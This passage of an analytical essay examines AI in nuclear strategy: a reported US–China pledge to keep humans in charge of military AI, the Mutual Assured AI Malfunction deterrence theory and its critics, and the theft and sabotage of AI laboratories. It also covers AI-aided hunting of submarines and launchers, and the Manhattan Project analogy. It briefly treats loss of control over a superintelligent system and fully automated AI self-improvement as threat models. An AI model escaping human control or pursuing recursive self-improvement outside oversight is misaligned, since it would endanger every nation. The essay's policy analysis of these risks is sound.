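Bessent's description is one side's official statement, made by a minister who does not run the armed forces. It may well be accurate, but it is hard to interpret because he seems to have described two different rules. The News International's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that humans should always be involved in "any" military decisions made by "SI", or superintelligence, the Trump administration's term for advanced AI. Faisal's *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (2026) quotes him more fully, and there he adds that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions".

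The first rule, read literally, would forbid an AI-controlled gun on a ship from shooting down an incoming missile by itself, though the second would probably allow it. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement would work.

The 2026 agreement nominally covers much more than the 2024 one, which applied only to nuclear use. But critics can more easily hold either government to the 2024 agreement, because they can quote its exact words.

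Neither promise covers the problem Williams describes, because a president who ordered a launch based on a false AI assessment would have kept both. The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review comes closer, promising a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. But that would still allow an analyst to approve an AI assessment without checking it.

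A stronger agreement would commit each country to keeping at least one warning channel that reaches its leaders without AI interpretation. Neither country could verify this inside the other's command posts, but each would have good reason to comply, because a country that launches on a false alarm can expect retaliation.

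## Theft, sabotage and deterrence between nuclear powers

Nuclear powers could also come into conflict over AI itself. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argue that no major power would let a rival build an AI strong enough to dominate it. They expect states to threaten to sabotage any such project, and think the threat could deter anyone from starting one. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War balance in which each side could destroy the other even after being attacked.

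Under their theory, espionage against AI laboratories is part of the nuclear balance. A state would have to spy on a rival's laboratories to know when to act, and it could use what it learned to catch up.

### The argument for deterrence by sabotage

The case rests on five premises:

1. A country that alone had superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, could dominate its rivals. It might build weapons that defeat their nuclear forces. It might also lose control of the AI, which would endanger them too.
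2. The lead could open up quickly. Once large numbers of AI agents do AI research without people, which Hendrycks and colleagues call an intelligence recursion, a gap of a few months could become decisive.
3. Rival governments would find out in time, because their intelligence agencies spy on AI companies anyway.
4. They could also stop it. Frontier AI needs huge data centres that are hard to bury, chips from a fragile supply chain, and companies whose security is weak.
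5. A government that expects rivals to wreck its project will therefore hold back.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe an escalation ladder that starts with spying. The next rung is covert sabotage, which includes stealing a model's weights as well as disrupting its training. Open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and wider hostilities follow. Theft counts as sabotage because it shrinks the victim's lead, even though the victim still has its model.

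In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, MAIM's proponents predict that it will become the "default regime". They also want governments to maintain it.

A country that can retaliate after a nuclear attack can let its rival keep thousands of missiles, but MAIM requires a country to act before anyone has attacked. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for a RAND project, Mazarr objects that MAIM inverts the logic of the Cold War, when neither superpower attacked the other because neither could gain by striking first.

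Hendrycks and Khoja (September 2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accept that MAIM is a form of preemption and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. By the following spring, the US was at war with Iran. The war had other causes too, but it makes Iran an awkward model for keeping the peace between countries that can destroy each other.

Other precedents are not much more reassuring. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear programme and American cyberattacks on North Korea's. Germany had no nuclear weapons to respond with, and North Korea built its bombs despite the attacks. Nobody has publicly documented a state sabotaging a frontier AI laboratory, so the theory has not been tested directly.

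### What spies would have to see

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that governments could follow a rival's progress closely enough for deterrence to work. Chips and data centres are fairly easy to count, but the count can mislead. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, American officials might think it was racing towards superintelligence. They might also miss a better training method, because satellite images would not show it. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025, partly because its developers had achieved so much with so little hardware.

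Spying on training methods would give a much better picture, but these methods are also among the most useful things to steal. An agent who reports that an American laboratory has halved its training costs tells Beijing how close the laboratory is, and perhaps how to do the same. The FBI could not tell from the agent's behaviour whether Beijing wanted to track the laboratory's progress or copy its methods. If the FBI arrested the agent, Beijing would know less about the laboratory and might assume the worst.

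Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility is a danger in any race to superintelligence, not only under MAIM. This is true, but a mistake is more dangerous under MAIM, because governments following it would attack based on their spies' reports. In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which each side studies the other with near-paranoia.

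Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that this is circular. A state cannot credibly threaten to punish something it cannot detect, and it would get inspections only if the threat had already worked. To avoid this problem, it would have to threaten something it can see, such as an ordinary data centre, which is closer to blackmail than deterrence.

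### Where to draw the line

A missile launch is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. Wildeford and Delaney call this a "salami slicing problem" in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*.

Hendrycks has proposed that the threshold for reacting should be thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. MIRI thinks this would be very late to react, and hard to identify. Laboratories already use AI in their research, and the share done by people could fall from 20% to 10% to 5% with no clear start to the recursion, in which AIs develop better AIs. Another critic, David Abecassis, argues that a recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time at months to years.

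They also argue that deterrence does not need exact thresholds. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the US power grid.

The comparison with attacks on power grids is weaker than it looks, because hackers who black out a country know they have done it, while a laboratory that keeps adding research agents could cross a vague threshold without noticing. A government can also simply stay away from the grid, but a laboratory that stayed well away from the threshold would give up the fastest route to better models, and its competitors would then take that route.

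MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Governments could monitor that far more easily, but they would have to give up or delay many of the benefits of advanced AI.

### Whether sabotage would work

Developers watch a training run closely and save copies as it proceeds, so they can return to the last good copy if someone corrupts the run. MIRI notes that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of the machines it could have reached. In tabletop exercises on AI competition that MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both sides but didn't stop either.

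A physical attack could do more damage than a cyberattack, but it would be far more dangerous. Mazarr argues that neither the US nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets on the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney note that the US said in 2018 it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike, and a missile attack on an American data centre would be a more serious provocation. China's leaders might choose to accept an American lead in AI rather than risk nuclear retaliation.

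Copies of the weights would survive an attack on the data centre, because a 2,000-gigabyte model fits on one hard drive and any sensible company keeps a backup elsewhere. The company would still lose its chips, and without them it could not run many copies of the model or train the next one. A strike is therefore better at interrupting recursive self-improvement, which needs enormous computing power, than at eliminating a model that already exists.

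Theft can increase the risk that one state attacks another's data centres. If China copied an American model and then destroyed the data centres that ran the original, it would move from behind to ahead, provided it had enough chips. An American government that discovered the theft might fear such an attack and strike Chinese data centres first. A theft that narrows the gap could therefore look like preparation for an attack, even though it should reduce tension according to the theory of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

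Hendrycks and Khoja say that sabotage can be useful even if it only causes delay. A country that continues its project has to spend heavily on protecting it, which leaves less for research. If it also refuses to negotiate, its rivals learn that its intentions are hostile and can "justifiably consider sober next steps". Hendrycks and Khoja do not spell out these steps, which presumably include more violent attacks. MIRI similarly argues that if sabotage can only delay a project, a country that expects to win world dominance will accept the delay. Its rivals will then have to threaten wider punishment, so MAIM will depend on the threat of the war it is meant to prevent.

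### Security that hides too much

Better security at the laboratories makes theft harder, but it also prevents a rival state from monitoring their work or interfering with it by milder means. Hendrycks and colleagues think that security strong enough to stop a superpower is implausible and would raise the risk of escalation. By this reasoning, it is not bad that OpenAI and Anthropic cannot reliably keep out a capable state.

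*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects could resist hacking and covert sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missiles, a situation it calls "dangerously unstable". Hendrycks and Khoja see a similar danger with countries that have weak AI industries. Russia, for example, might choose preventive war if it no longer hoped to disrupt its rivals' projects or steal their best models.

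Spying can help stabilize deterrence between nuclear powers, but a laboratory cannot leave itself open only to the spies who have that effect. A security gap that lets China check on an American project may also let North Korea copy the model, and North Korea is not part of any understanding between the United States and China.

Other RAND strategists want to make AI systems harder to attack, rather than deliberately leave them vulnerable. Mazarr would hide, disperse and harden them so that nobody could hope to disable them, and have the US and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise want an AI industry that can absorb an attack, along with ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons. This is closer to what kept the Cold War stable, when each side made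 its forces hard to destroy. But a country racing for dominance would also build hidden, hardened data centres, and a promise not to attack would do little to reassure its rival.

The two approaches are partly compatible, because a rival can judge how dangerous a laboratory's work is without having its weights. The rival needs to know how many chips the laboratory has, where they are, and how many are doing AI research. Hendrycks and Khoja propose chips that can prove their location and AI-assisted inspections of data centres. A country could in principle disclose this information and still guard its weights at RAND's highest level.

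The last of the three is much the hardest. A million agents improving the next model use about as much electricity as a million agents writing software for customers, so inspectors would have to look at the work itself to tell them apart. That work contains the training methods that a laboratory most wants to keep secret. Software that examined the work and reported only totals might solve this, but both governments would have to trust it, and neither has much reason to trust code written by the other.

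### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

MAIM's first premise is more convincing if a lead in AI could eliminate a rival's second-strike capability. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a "transparent ocean", in which AI-assisted sensors locate missile submarines, and expect AI to help find mobile launchers on land. Advanced hacking could also cut leaders off from their forces.

AI helps because the search involves far more images and recordings than people can study. It can also combine weak clues, such as a faint sound, a radio signal and an unusual supply convoy. But it cannot detect a signal that never reaches a sensor. Seawater blocks most radio waves within metres and light within a few hundred metres, so submarine hunters rely mainly on sound. The quietest submarines are hardly louder than the sea around them.

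Launchers on land are easier to see, but they move. If a satellite spots one travelling at 40 kilometres an hour and a missile needs 30 minutes to reach it, the launcher could be anywhere within 20 kilometres when the missile arrives, an area of about 1,250 square kilometres. If the missile comes from a nearby submarine and takes ten minutes, the area falls to about 140 square kilometres. Roads and terrain narrow it further, and AI could save more minutes by recognising the launcher sooner. In the 1991 Gulf War, American and allied aircraft spent weeks hunting Iraq's mobile missiles, and a later US Air Force study could not confirm that they had destroyed a single launcher. Sensors are now far better, but Iraq's open desert was easier to search than China's mountains and tunnels.

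A disarming attack also has to be nearly perfect. If an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, independently of the others, it has only about a 0.6% chance of destroying them all (0.95¹⁰⁰), and an average of five would survive. For a 90% chance of destroying them all, it would need about a 99.9% chance against each one. In practice the chances are not independent, because an AI system that could detect launchers under one country's camouflage might find every launcher that used it but miss every launcher that used a new kind.

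The defender can also use AI. RAND's study of AI and warfare, by Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026), treats hiding and finding as a competition between two sides that both have AI. One of its contributors, Edward Geist, argued in a 2023 book that AI could increase uncertainty in war, because the hiding side can use it to design decoys and false signals. Countries can also build more weapons. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimated in 2025 that China had at least 600 nuclear warheads and was adding about 100 a year.

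An attacker trying to disrupt nuclear command would face a similar problem, because it could not rehearse the operation against the real system without revealing it and would have to trust that it would work the first time. A state can prepare for lost communications, as Britain does by giving its submarine commanders sealed letters from the prime minister. Wildeford and Delaney think that nuclear powers could probably harden their systems enough to keep a credible deterrent, even if they fell behind in AI.

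The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) presents a different route to a disarming strike. It accepts that such a strike is nearly impossible today, but expects that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold. Costs matter because a country can overwhelm missile defences if adding a warhead costs less than shooting one down, for example $30 million against $100 million. If AI cut only the cost of shooting one down, to $10 million, the defending country would have the advantage.

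That would take years of construction visible to satellites, and the other side could respond with cheap decoys. The reversal would last only until the other side had comparable AI, so one stolen model could undo much of it. This gives the leading country a reason to guard its model weights and its rivals a strong reason to want them.

Mazarr thinks AI is unlikely to produce weapons that could effectively disarm a rival, because he expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly. That expectation is the weaker part of his case, since AI has repeatedly advanced faster than experts expected. The physical limits are a better reason for doubt, because however fast AI does the research, someone still has to build sensors to detect submarines and deploy them across an ocean. But nobody can rule out that a superintelligent AI would invent a new way of detecting them.

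A country might act merely because it fears that a rival's AI could threaten its nuclear forces. A 2018 RAND study concluded that AI's effect on nuclear strategy depends at least as much on what adversaries believe it can do as on what it can actually do. A government that doubts its forces would survive an attack may keep them on higher alert or plan to launch as soon as its sensors report one, which makes a false alarm far more dangerous. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, states that are confident in their second-strike capability are less likely to take dangerous risks with AI in their nuclear forces. Countries with the smallest arsenals therefore have the most reason to automate, even though they have the least margin for error.

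### Whether AI is like the bomb

In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI, and in February 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) argues that such comparisons are misdirecting AI policy. She thinks analysts have neglected three parts of the analogy: command and control, safety, and the idea of a new Manhattan Project.

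Gibbons finds the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons helpful on one point. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can make an almost equally personal decision to release a powerful model. Many Americans are uneasy about giving one person so much power in either case. But a nuclear weapon kills when a government uses it, and no nuclear power sells its weapons to the public, whereas a released model does harm later, through users the company may never have heard of. Gibbons thinks the priority is to give the US government space and time to deal with these dangers, and that a race would take both away.

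The scientists on the original Manhattan Project also misjudged their race. They feared that Germany was ahead, and American investigators learned only in late 1944 that the Germans were nowhere near building a bomb. The Soviet Union did catch up, with the help of its spies at Los Alamos. For anyone planning an AI race, this history is as much a warning about bad intelligence and poor laboratory security as a model of fast work.

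The nuclear analogy is stronger for chips than for model weights. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) points out that a nuclear explosion and a large language model both need finite physical inputs, which governments can try to control. Chips are a little like enriched uranium in this respect. Weights are different because a thief can make a thousand copies of them, which is impossible with stolen plutonium. The owner of plutonium can also discover a theft by weighing what is left, but checking what is left doesn't reveal a theft of weights, because the owner still has the original.

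In *Against historic normalization*, the historian Adam Tooze (2026) worries that such comparisons are too comforting. He observes that people choose historical parallels with tolerable endings, such as the nuclear arms race, which governments managed. Hendrycks and Khoja would reply that they used MAD only to explain MAIM, and that their argument rests on AI's own features. That is mostly fair, but the name still gives an untested proposal some of the authority of a system that has lasted for decades.

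Gibbons's point about company heads is also a problem for MAIM. Deterrence normally works on governments that control their own weapons. If China threatened to sabotage an American recursion, it would be threatening Washington, but the decision to start might belong to Sam Altman at OpenAI or Dario Amodei at Anthropic, who both have competitors that could start first. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks. A president could promise Xi, in talks like those in Shenzhen, that no American laboratory would cross a given line. To keep that promise, the president would need inspectors who could tell when a laboratory was close to the line, and the legal power to make it stop.
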